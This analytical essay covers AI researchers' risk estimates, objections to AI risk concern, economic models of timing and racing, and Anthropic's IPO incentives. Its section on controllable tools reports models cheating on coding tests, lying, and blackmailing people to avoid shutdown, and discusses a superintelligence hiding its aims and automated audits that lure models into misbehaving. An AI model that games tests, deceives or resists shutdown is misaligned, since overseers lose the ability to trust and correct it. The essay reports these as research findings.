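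Answers to the extinction questions were inconsistent. One random group gave a median chance of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A second group gave a median chance of 10% that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. The second figure should be no larger than the first, since loss of control is only one way AI could cause this. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

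The most extreme example comes from a survey of the public, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute first showed people from the same sample some examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI, a 600,000-fold drop in the AI figure.

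The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which change mattered. It also doesn't show which answer is closer to what people believe. Asking for a percentage may draw people towards numbers between 1 and 99, and a list that includes lightning deaths may draw them towards tiny ones. Many respondents may have had no settled figure before they were asked.

In the earlier illustration, a 5% chance of catastrophe gave an expected loss of 200 million lives. If that 5% really stood for 1 in 30 million, the expected loss would be about 130 lives, and ignoring the risk would be reasonable.

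In *FAQ*, Grace (2025) doubts that AI researchers make this mistake, arguing that someone who means one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Grace knew of only one such experiment, and would expect people who have thought harder about AI risk to give lower figures if the effect were general. Their estimates were somewhat higher, with a median of 9% on the extinction questions against 5% for those who had thought about it little. The first argument works against careless rounding but is weaker against anchoring, where the format itself suggests a number. The higher estimates could also arise because people who are already worried think about the subject more. Repeating the experiment on AI researchers would do more to settle the question than either argument.

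Researchers can also misreport the answers to a survey question. In its first survey, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually say each description fitted best. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that forecasting that Joe Biden would get 55% of the vote would not mean he had a 55% chance of winning. The institute corrected its report. In its 2026 question about AGI, the institute avoided the problem by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

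### Should surveys ask for probabilities at all?

O'Donovan and colleagues think AI Impacts was wrong to ask researchers in its survey for the probability of extinction. They say the question treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

Some researchers whom AI Impacts invited to take its survey had similar complaints, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, and he doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam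 took part but regretted it because the survey's questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

Dietterich's first objection applies to the question about long-run outcomes but not to the three separate extinction questions, which made no such assumption and had median answers of 5% or 10%. One of those three also specified loss of control as the cause, although that is still a very broad description of a mechanism.

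Grace gives two reasons for asking anyway. First, the survey disproves the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Second, governments have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. Grace accepts that the figures are rough and that nobody should act on the exact numbers.

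The first reason is the stronger one, because even a badly calibrated answer of 5% shows that a respondent hasn't dismissed the danger. The UCL question instead shows what researchers think of first when they consider what could go wrong, which is closer to a measure of attention. Anyone looking for neglect would want to ask the same people both questions.

The two teams also disagree about whose sample is better, and AI Impacts has the advantage. It paid respondents $50, described the topic vaguely as the future of AI progress, and heard from 15% of the people it reached. The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses it analysed come to about 4% of those invited. The team offered no payment and accepts that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply.

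A response rate of 15% could still bias the results considerably. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspected that busy senior people would do the same. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, but those who did respond gave much the same answers about risk as everyone else. Grace also checked whether people already worried about AI had inflated the results, by looking only at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Worried respondents are therefore unlikely to have produced the headline figure, but many of the estimates came from people who had barely considered the question.

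### How many work on safety?

None of these surveys measured the share of AI papers or laboratory staff devoted to safety. The closest figure is Grace's rough upper limit on the share of AI Impacts respondents who belong to the AI safety community, meaning people whose professional focus is reducing existential risk from AI. The limit is 10.3%, the share of respondents who said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, because people in that community would almost certainly say so.

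The true share of the whole field is probably well below the ceiling, because many people take a keen interest in a subject without working on it, and because Grace thinks safety researchers were more likely than others to take the survey.

But the ceiling covers only safety work in a narrow sense. Elsewhere in the survey, Grace and colleagues defined AI safety research as any AI-related research that aims mainly to reduce risks rather than improve capabilities. That would include someone who develops ways to find bias in hiring software and has never thought about superhuman machines. Counts of "safety researchers" could therefore differ several-fold depending on the definition used.

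Neither survey represents the staff of frontier laboratories well. In the AI Impacts survey, industry workers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and 77% of the UCL sample worked in universities or research organisations. Laboratory staff who don't publish would not have been invited to either survey.

Even with these limits, far more researchers want safety research to have a higher priority (70%) than specialise in reducing existential risk (10% at most). This does not prove that the other 60% are neglecting anything, because the question was about what society should do. A specialist in computer vision can consistently want more safety research and think that somebody else would be better at it.

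### Do people with short timelines worry more?

We can learn little from these surveys' averages about people who expect transformative AI within ten years, because such people are probably a minority in all of them. If they made up a tenth of the AI Impacts sample, the overall median would hardly change whether they all put the chance of extinction at zero or all put it at 50%. The UCL team did not ask about dates.

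A few results connect timelines with concern, though each has a serious weakness. In the UCL survey, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. But the survey did not define AGI, and respondents could think it inevitable without expecting it soon.

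In the AI Impacts data, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years earlier than the others. Their median answer to the extinction questions was also higher, at 10% compared with 5% for those who studied in Europe or North America. This fits the idea that people who expect powerful AI sooner see more danger in it. But the groups may differ in many other ways, and a comparison of regions can't show that the same individuals held both views.

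One smaller survey reached a group in which short timelines are common. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk surveyed those attending, and 59 agreed to share their answers. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical work. Of the 59 respondents, 73% thought AGI was at least as likely as not by 2035, and their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25) and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

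All three results suggest that short timelines and worry are correlated. The last is the most direct but the least representative, because it comes from a meeting on existential risk. People who expect AGI soon but feel relaxed about it have little reason to attend such a meeting, so the sample is most likely to miss the people this question is about.

Part of this gap would be easy to fill, because Grace and colleagues have published their anonymised data. About 1,700 respondents gave usable forecasts for high-level machine intelligence, and nearly all respondents answered the question about extremely bad outcomes. Anyone could select the respondents who expected such machines within ten years and check how much danger they saw. Finding out what those respondents did about the danger would take a different kind of study.

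## Can someone expect transformative AI soon and reasonably not worry?

Some well-known skeptics of AI risk do not expect transformative AI soon, so they don't show that someone can expect it and reasonably not worry. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology" that will take decades to spread through high-stakes work. They also think people can keep AI safe by controlling it, without aligning it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both views, and was written by forecasters at AI Futures Project who expect AI to begin rapidly improving itself within two to ten years. Control is easier to believe in when the technology arrives slowly, so people who expect transformative AI soon can't simply adopt Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in it.

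Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorted 35 objections to worrying about AI into six groups: priorities, technical, AI safety, ethical, biased and miscellaneous. Expecting transformative AI soon rules out several, such as the claims that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) is impossible or too far off. The remaining objections include the claims that AI can be just a tool (technical), that ordinary research will solve the problem (miscellaneous) and that present harms matter more (priorities). The paper gives one line to the claim that AI's benefits dwarf its risks, in a list of objections left for later, but that claim has since received the most careful treatment.

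Yampolskiy answers most objections in a few sentences and thinks a sharp mind would struggle to study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. Thorstad studied that literature and remained unconvinced, so the objections deserve fuller replies.

### AI as a controllable tool

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in a passage Yampolskiy quotes that evolution gave people their desire for resources and influence, and that engineers have no reason to build such drives into machines. He said engineers would have to be both extremely talented and extremely careless to make a robot that destroyed everything in its way to fetch a coffee. Samuel said much the same to Wiener in 1960, but LeCun's point about engineers is a useful addition, since companies do test their products.

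The usual reply is instrumental convergence, but there is now more direct evidence. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, lists some failures of early models trained heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for succeeding at tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of these models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Their developers were talented and presumably didn't want the models to behave this way.

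Developers are also building more than tools. Matthew Barnett, who wants AI to advance faster, argues for doing so in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* (2026). When a reader suggested favouring specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, Barnett answered that general-purpose agents would do far more good, and that the same usefulness makes them risky. If he is right, keeping to safe tools would mean giving up much of what people who expect transformative AI soon look forward to.

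*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) gives a different reason to expect control. It argues that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because machines need people to mine metals, build power plants and make chips. Automating this work would take a long time, the paper argues, and each step would give people a chance to intervene. But dependence on people only gives a hostile machine a reason to wait until it no longer needs them. Someone who expects AI to do most jobs within ten years must also expect the chances to intervene to pass quickly, and those chances help only if somebody is watching for them.

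### Alignment in the normal course of development

Barnett argues that planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them at scale, saw what went wrong and fixed it. AI seems to be following the same path, Barnett says, because successive models have become better at doing what users want. Barnett had already argued in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that GPT-4's good behaviour probably shows that alignment generalises well, not just that the model understands morality.

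Leike has better evidence for this kind of optimism. In Anthropic's automated audits, one AI system tries to lure the model being tested into misbehaving, and another judges the result. Scores improved greatly between May and November 2025. Starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a few fairly simple additions to training reduced the blackmail and similar behaviour to essentially zero. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, also grants that most current models are pretty well aligned.

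The best reply is about later models, and Leike makes it too. Present work is "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Once they can't, they will be improving a model's score on a test they can neither inspect nor fully trust. Leike calls this the hard problem and says it is unsolved. The comparison with planes has the same weakness. Investigators learn from a crash because they can see that it happened and are alive to study it. If a superintelligence hid its aims, they might neither notice the failure nor survive to study it.

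The normal course of development also includes a lot of deliberate effort on safety. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try", and that political will and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Anthropic's blackmail problem went away because people employed to look for such problems found it and worked on it.

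### AI that makes AI safe

Leike thinks people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. That model can then work on aligning its successors, so people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. McCarthy similarly planned in 1972 to ask the machine for advice, but Leike adds a way to check the answers, since human researchers can still follow work at their own level in their own field. While at OpenAI, Leike told 80,000 Hours that judging work is usually easier than producing it, including in alignment research.

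Part of this has already happened. By January 2026 Claude was writing almost all of the Anthropic team's research code and could run most standard experiments with little help. In an informal poll, the company's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

Progress has been poor on what Leike calls fuzzy tasks, which depend on judgment and have no clear right answer. Leike hopes to get around this by starting where results are measurable. A reader's comment under the essay explains why that may not be enough. Science corrects its errors because separate groups make different mistakes, but copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. Research also involves small judgments throughout, such as what to plot and which pattern to mention, so nobody can separate them out and check them. The plan may still work, but automated researchers could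 do well on average while sharing a mistake that nobody catches.

Leike is more optimistic about alignment than ever, but he still works on it. He warns that faster AI research may leave little time to solve it. A capabilities researcher can reasonably be reassured by his optimism, but only as long as others do the safety work it depends on.

### Present harms first

Richards and colleagues want attention to go to surveillance, disinformation, military misuse and the effects of AI on workers. They compare the case for prioritising extinction risk to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. They point out that societies spend little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is improbable.

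This is a good argument against acting on tiny probabilities, but the median AI researcher's estimate is 5%, and the case for spending money does not depend on infinite stakes. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) used the value of about $10 million that American agencies put on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. Jones then allowed for the possibility that much of the money would achieve little, and still found that spending at least 1% of national output a year was justified in most scenarios, even with no weight on future generations. The exceptions mostly combined a low risk with ineffective spending.

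Richards and colleagues also ask why people who find the danger plausible do not want to stop all AI research. They suspect that most researchers would refuse to stop, and infer that at some level these researchers regard extinction as a distant prospect. That inference holds only if people act on what they believe, which is in doubt here.

Focusing on present harms makes more sense for someone who thinks superintelligence is far away. If timelines are short, the later harms may come only a few years after the present ones. Work on misuse is a partial exception, since a researcher who tries to keep AI from helping people make biological weapons is addressing a catastrophic risk.

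### The cost of delay in lives

Barnett's main argument is that delaying AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Most extinction scenarios involve extraordinarily capable AI, which could also cure diseases and slow ageing. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point.

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of eight billion. If AI would have prevented all of those deaths, delaying it by a year saves more lives than it loses only if the delay cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Barnett thinks that the risk is very low and that delay would barely reduce it. Whether delay is worthwhile depends more on those two estimates than on the ethics.

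Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, worked out the trade-off more formally. Suppose that AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, but carries a chance δ each year of killing everyone. After T years consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Society chooses T, and another year is worth the risk as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss and the right side is the gain. In the United States v is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year.

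With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, society should start using the AI and stop when v reaches 10. As people get richer, v rises because they get less from extra money and have more to lose by dying. How fast it rises depends on risk aversion, which Jones writes as γ. The higher γ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value.

- If γ is 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is about one in three.
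- If γ is 2, a 57% rise in consumption is enough. That takes four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.
- If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start, because 2% × 6 is already more than 10%.

Jones says that the yearly risks are made up, and a second version of the model doesn't use them. It compares welfare with and without AI to find the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking. The results below assume that AI either raises growth from 2% to 10% or immediately makes consumption infinite. AI may also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

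| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or more, there is a limit to how much anyone can benefit from consumption, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. That limit does not apply to the benefit of living longer. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% and has a γ of 2 should therefore be nearly indifferent to going ahead with AI if it brings only growth, and should go ahead if it also halves the death rate.

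Jones's model leaves out spending on safety and waiting for the risk to fall. It also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and many people would disagree. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to allow for pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, and the corrected version favours pausing in some cases.

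Yampolskiy had dismissed the "Let's gamble" objection by saying that civilisation is a poor thing to gamble with. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) answers that everyone alive will die anyway, so building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than Russian roulette. People have about 40 years left on average, and Bostrom estimates that they would have about 1,400 if superintelligence ended ageing. If x is the risk that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it at once raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so by this measure any risk below 97% is worth taking. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people gained only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

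Waiting makes sense if safety work is reducing the risk fast enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model, the time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1 in 40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. If that work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is about 19%. Starting from a risk of 50%, people should wait about nine years. Starting from 5%, they should not wait at all.

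Bostrom also considers a version in which safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In that case, it is often better to move quickly until AGI exists and then pause for some months or a few years before putting it into full use.

All of this counts only people alive now. A note at the head of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that the best timeline overall also depends on other important factors. Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that future generations are too important to set aside for later work. He adds that most people would be appalled by the bargain, and that Bostrom does not mention asking for their consent. This last objection is hard to answer, because a patient chooses to have surgery, while a few companies or governments would make this choice for everyone.

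Even if Bostrom is right, that doesn't mean the danger deserves little attention. A patient who accepts a risky operation still wants the best surgeon available. In the basic model, for any given launch date, more people survive if safety work goes faster. Someone with short timelines can reasonably think the risk is low, or worth taking, but none of these arguments is a good reason not to look into the risk.

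### Motivated reasoning

People can also arrive at these arguments because they like the conclusions. In motivated reasoning, people hold evidence for a conclusion they like to a lower standard than evidence against it, usually without noticing. This differs from lying, which Yampolskiy illustrates with oil companies that denied a link to climate change despite knowing better. He thinks AI developers find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe, because their careers, reputations and stock options depend on that product.

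Yampolskiy also quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum, who suggests that people may reject the prospect of superintelligence because it threatens their sense of worth. That may help explain why some people doubt that superintelligence is coming, but it doesn't fit people with short timelines well, since they already accept the prospect. Ambition is a likelier motive for them. Häggström suspects this motive in Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and remarks that high intelligence doesn't reliably protect against motivated reasoning. But Häggström offers little evidence for the suspicion, and one could suspect something similar of safety researchers, whose careers depend on there being a danger.

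Whether the replies above are correct does not depend on the motives of the people making them. Motives do matter when deciding how far to trust a judgment that someone has not explained, and three tests can help with that decision.

One test is whether someone held the view before having a stake in it. Barnett listed reasons for optimism about AI in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* in April 2024, before co-founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, in 2025. The company can't have caused that optimism, but it could still make the view harder to give up. People who have defended a position in public for years also have a reputation at stake before any money is involved. Failing this test shows even less, because someone who becomes less worried after joining a laboratory may have been swayed by the salary or may have learned something there. Amodei claims, in a passage Häggström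 quotes, that people who don't build AI systems every day badly misjudge how often neat theories about them fail.

A better test is whether someone becomes more or less worried as the evidence changes. Leike was optimistic in 2022, grew nervous enough in 2025 to write a worried internal memo, and became more optimistic than ever after the audits improved. The memo is better evidence of good judgment than the return to optimism, because it went against both his earlier position and his employer's interests. His renewed optimism relies largely on a measure that Anthropic uses on its own models and that Leike calls very imperfect.

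The test is stricter when people say beforehand what would change their minds. Barnett does this for delay, giving specific numbers. On deception, Barnett sees no evidence that the models' good behaviour is an act, but doesn't say what would count as evidence. Good behaviour in ordinary use doesn't rule out deception, because a model waiting for an opportunity to act differently would behave just as well as an honest one.

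The last test, which can be applied to a single text, is whether someone holds benefits and dangers to the same standard. Richards and colleagues say that unknowns grow so fast the further ahead one looks that planning around long-range forecasts of AI is impractical. Yet they expect future AI to play an important part in clean power and its energy efficiency to improve dramatically. Yampolskiy fails in the other direction, by multiplying a tiny chance of superintelligence by "the infinite value of the Universe" to show that the danger matters. The same calculation would make the benefits infinite too. Bostrom does better by making both the risk and the benefit explicit, so a reader can change either. A double standard is a flaw in an argument, but a reader can't tell from it whether the cause was a motive or carelessness.

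Most researchers have published nothing about AI risk, so the first two tests are hard to apply to them. An interviewer could still ask them what result would make them more worried, and whether they have checked if anyone has found it. If someone expects transformative AI within ten years and can name such a result but has never checked, they are neglecting the risk.

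## How do pay, careers and competition draw effort away from safety?

Money can sway researchers' judgment about AI risk, but it can also draw effort away from safety even when their judgment is sound. Employers pay for work they can sell, and most people who would benefit from preventing a catastrophe are not their customers. Companies also stand to lose less in a catastrophe than they put at risk, and competition gives them more to lose by being careful.

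### What employers reward

Customers may pay within months for work that makes an AI model better at writing software. Work that lowers the chance of a catastrophe benefits billions of people, but almost none of them pay the laboratory for it. In the earlier illustration, each extra person doing safety work saved at least 200 lives in expectation, but saving those lives would add nothing to a laboratory's sales. A laboratory that set pay by revenue would therefore pay more to the person improving the model's software skills, even if its managers thought the safety work mattered more.

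Good comparisons of what laboratories pay the two groups are scarce, so it is hard to say how far real salaries follow this logic. There is more evidence about careers. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, examined the incentives behind safety research at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They expected companies to favour techniques that bring quick benefits over those that need years of research. A researcher who wants management's support therefore has a reason to work on the quicker techniques.

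Publication has a more mixed effect. Some research makes AI systems both safer and more capable, and Delaney and colleagues note that a company may keep such research secret because publishing it would help competitors. Secrecy hurts researchers whose reputations rest on papers, but it presumably affects capability researchers even more. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what is going on inside a model, is fairly safe to publish and doesn't require the largest models, so it suits an academic career well.

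Promotion probably favours capability work, though this is inferred, not measured. An engineer can point to a higher test score or a product that sells, but a safety researcher who has prevented an accident usually can't show it, because nobody can tell whether the accident would have happened. The exception is work on problems that someone has already measured, such as the blackmail that Leike's colleagues at Anthropic trained out of its models.

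People also take jobs for reasons other than pay. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls hesitating in 2022 between Anthropic and a two-month contract with OpenAI's governance team. One of Anthropic's co-founders told him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted the co-founder. Vendrov now thinks he decided to join at that moment. This is one junior employee's recollection, so it can't show what is typical. But the chance to be near important decisions could attract people who care about AI risk at least as much as it attracts people who don't.

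### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic held its initial public offering on 19 November 2026. At the offer price of $83, its 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion of shares, or about $44 million each, according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*. Holdings varied widely. Not counting the founders, 598 employees had more than $100 million, according to a later article by Fore (2026), *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*.

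Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. They therefore have to keep at least 55% of their shares for some time after that, and the value of those shares depends on the share price. If a delayed model cut the price by 10%, an employee with the average holding would lose $4.4 million on paper.

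These shares give everyone at the company, including the safety staff, a reason to want it to grow. They do not reward capability work over safety work, because an alignment researcher and a sales manager own the same stock. If the money has an effect, it is more likely to make people reluctant to back a slowdown than to make safety researchers change teams. Even that effect may be smaller than we would expect from the $4.4 million, since one employee's objection will rarely move the share price.

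The sale could also make some people bolder. Someone with the average holding could have raised about $4.4 million before tax on the first day, enough to resign and speak freely without worrying about money.

Anthropic has tried to limit the pull of money. Its seven co-founders, worth about $19.9 billion each at the offer price, have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave each with about $4 billion. In Vendrov's time, a recruiter asked him whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his. A pledge reduces what a person stands to gain, but anyone who plans to give shares to good causes still wants the share price to be high. The company has also asked job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero, as Fore reported in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, but any candidate can guess the right answer, so the question is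 a weak filter.

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026, *Fortune*) describes divisions that the sale exposed. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and most early staff came from the AI safety community. On the day of the sale, more than 100 people protested outside the company's San Francisco headquarters and demanded a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones without human direction. One of them was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

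Three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew past 5,000 people. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision and wants AI companies to compete on safety.

The article is good evidence that some former allies have turned against Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that money changed anyone's behaviour inside the company. Anthropic hired thousands of people over the same years, and rapid hiring could weaken a company's culture whatever it paid. Coxon left only two months before the sale, so the prospect of it did not keep him at the company, although former employees can often keep shares they have already earned. A better test would compare what employees said and did about safety before and after they were free to sell their shares.

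### Costs that fall on other people

A company can also take too much risk when its managers are well informed and unmoved by their own shareholdings. Economists call a cost that someone's decision imposes on others an external cost. Suppose that launching a model early would earn a company $2 billion and add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The company can lose at most $1 trillion, because its owners can't lose more than their shares are worth. The expected losses are

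company: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

society: 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

The company expects a net gain of $1 billion, so it launches, even though society as a whole would be $8 billion worse off. The company would hold back only if the launch added more than 0.2 percentage points to the risk, but society would be better off if it held back at anything above 0.02 percentage points.

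These figures are invented, but the company's are realistic in scale. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate, $2 billion is about eleven days of sales. The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

The example leaves out what an early launch is worth to customers beyond the price they pay. If that came to more than $8 billion, the early launch would be better for society too. Barnett, who thinks faster AI would save many lives, would probably say that this benefit is often that large.

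The gap between the company's loss and the total loss widens as the disaster gets worse. American agencies value a life at $10 million, so a million deaths amount to a loss of $10 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, which is a tenth of the total. If eight billion people died, the loss would be $80,000 trillion, and the company would bear about 0.001% of it. Its owners and managers would die too, which gives them a reason for caution apart from the company's finances.

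Courts normally reduce the harm companies do to others by making them pay for it, but a company can't pay more than it has. An insurer that covered the full loss could help, because it would charge more for a riskier launch. But *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

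Anthropic gave that warning in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. The risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. It includes the possibility of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a prospectus is meant to protect investors, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic's contains little about the risks to everyone else. Chakravorti wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public.

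Anthropic's legal form is meant to let its directors consider losses to outsiders. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests with those of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can elect a majority of the board. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company.

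A board that took this duty seriously could refuse the early launch or approve it, because a duty to balance interests does not specify how much weight each one gets. The founders and employees have the most money at stake, while the trust's members were chosen for having none. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

### The race model

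A company that cared about the full $10 billion might still launch early if it expected a rival to do so anyway. Such competition is a form of production pressure, which is pressure from schedules, budgets and rivals that makes it harder to be cautious. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares it to the pressure on NASA before the *Challenger* disaster and on Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

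Anthropic's finances suggest how a company with plenty of cash can still come under such pressure. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand in October, before the share sale, but had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, which it can do only if it keeps growing. Its revenue rose 45% in three months, yet Mowshowitz calls the quarter disappointing and says Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI. On his reading of the prospectus, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, and it leaves most of any slowdown to the industry as a whole. A company trying to attract investors has a reason to play down what it would give up for safety, so the filing may understate what Anthropic would do alone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says it has already given up revenue and "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead.

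*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race affects safety when the first team to build a powerful AI wins everything. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

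A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. At μ = 1, the most capable possible team taking full precautions only ties with the least capable possible team taking none.

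Suppose two teams, with μ = 1 and e = 1, have chosen the same safety level s, and neither knows how capable either team is. One team considers lowering its safety level by a small amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε. Winning is worth s more to it than losing, so it gains ε × s.
- It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the chance of disaster is now higher by ε. That costs it ε × ½.

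A team gains by cutting safety as long as s is greater than ½. Starting from complete safety, each team therefore has a reason to keep cutting until both reach ½. This is the Nash equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster there is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed completely safe.

Both teams would suffer from the disaster themselves and count it as the worst possible result, yet they still end up with a one-in-two chance of it.

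The general formula for teams that know nothing about capability is

s = μ / (e × n)

with s staying at 1 if the right side is larger than that. More teams and more enmity both lower safety, and a greater role for ability raises it. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the three formulas give these chances of disaster:

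| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

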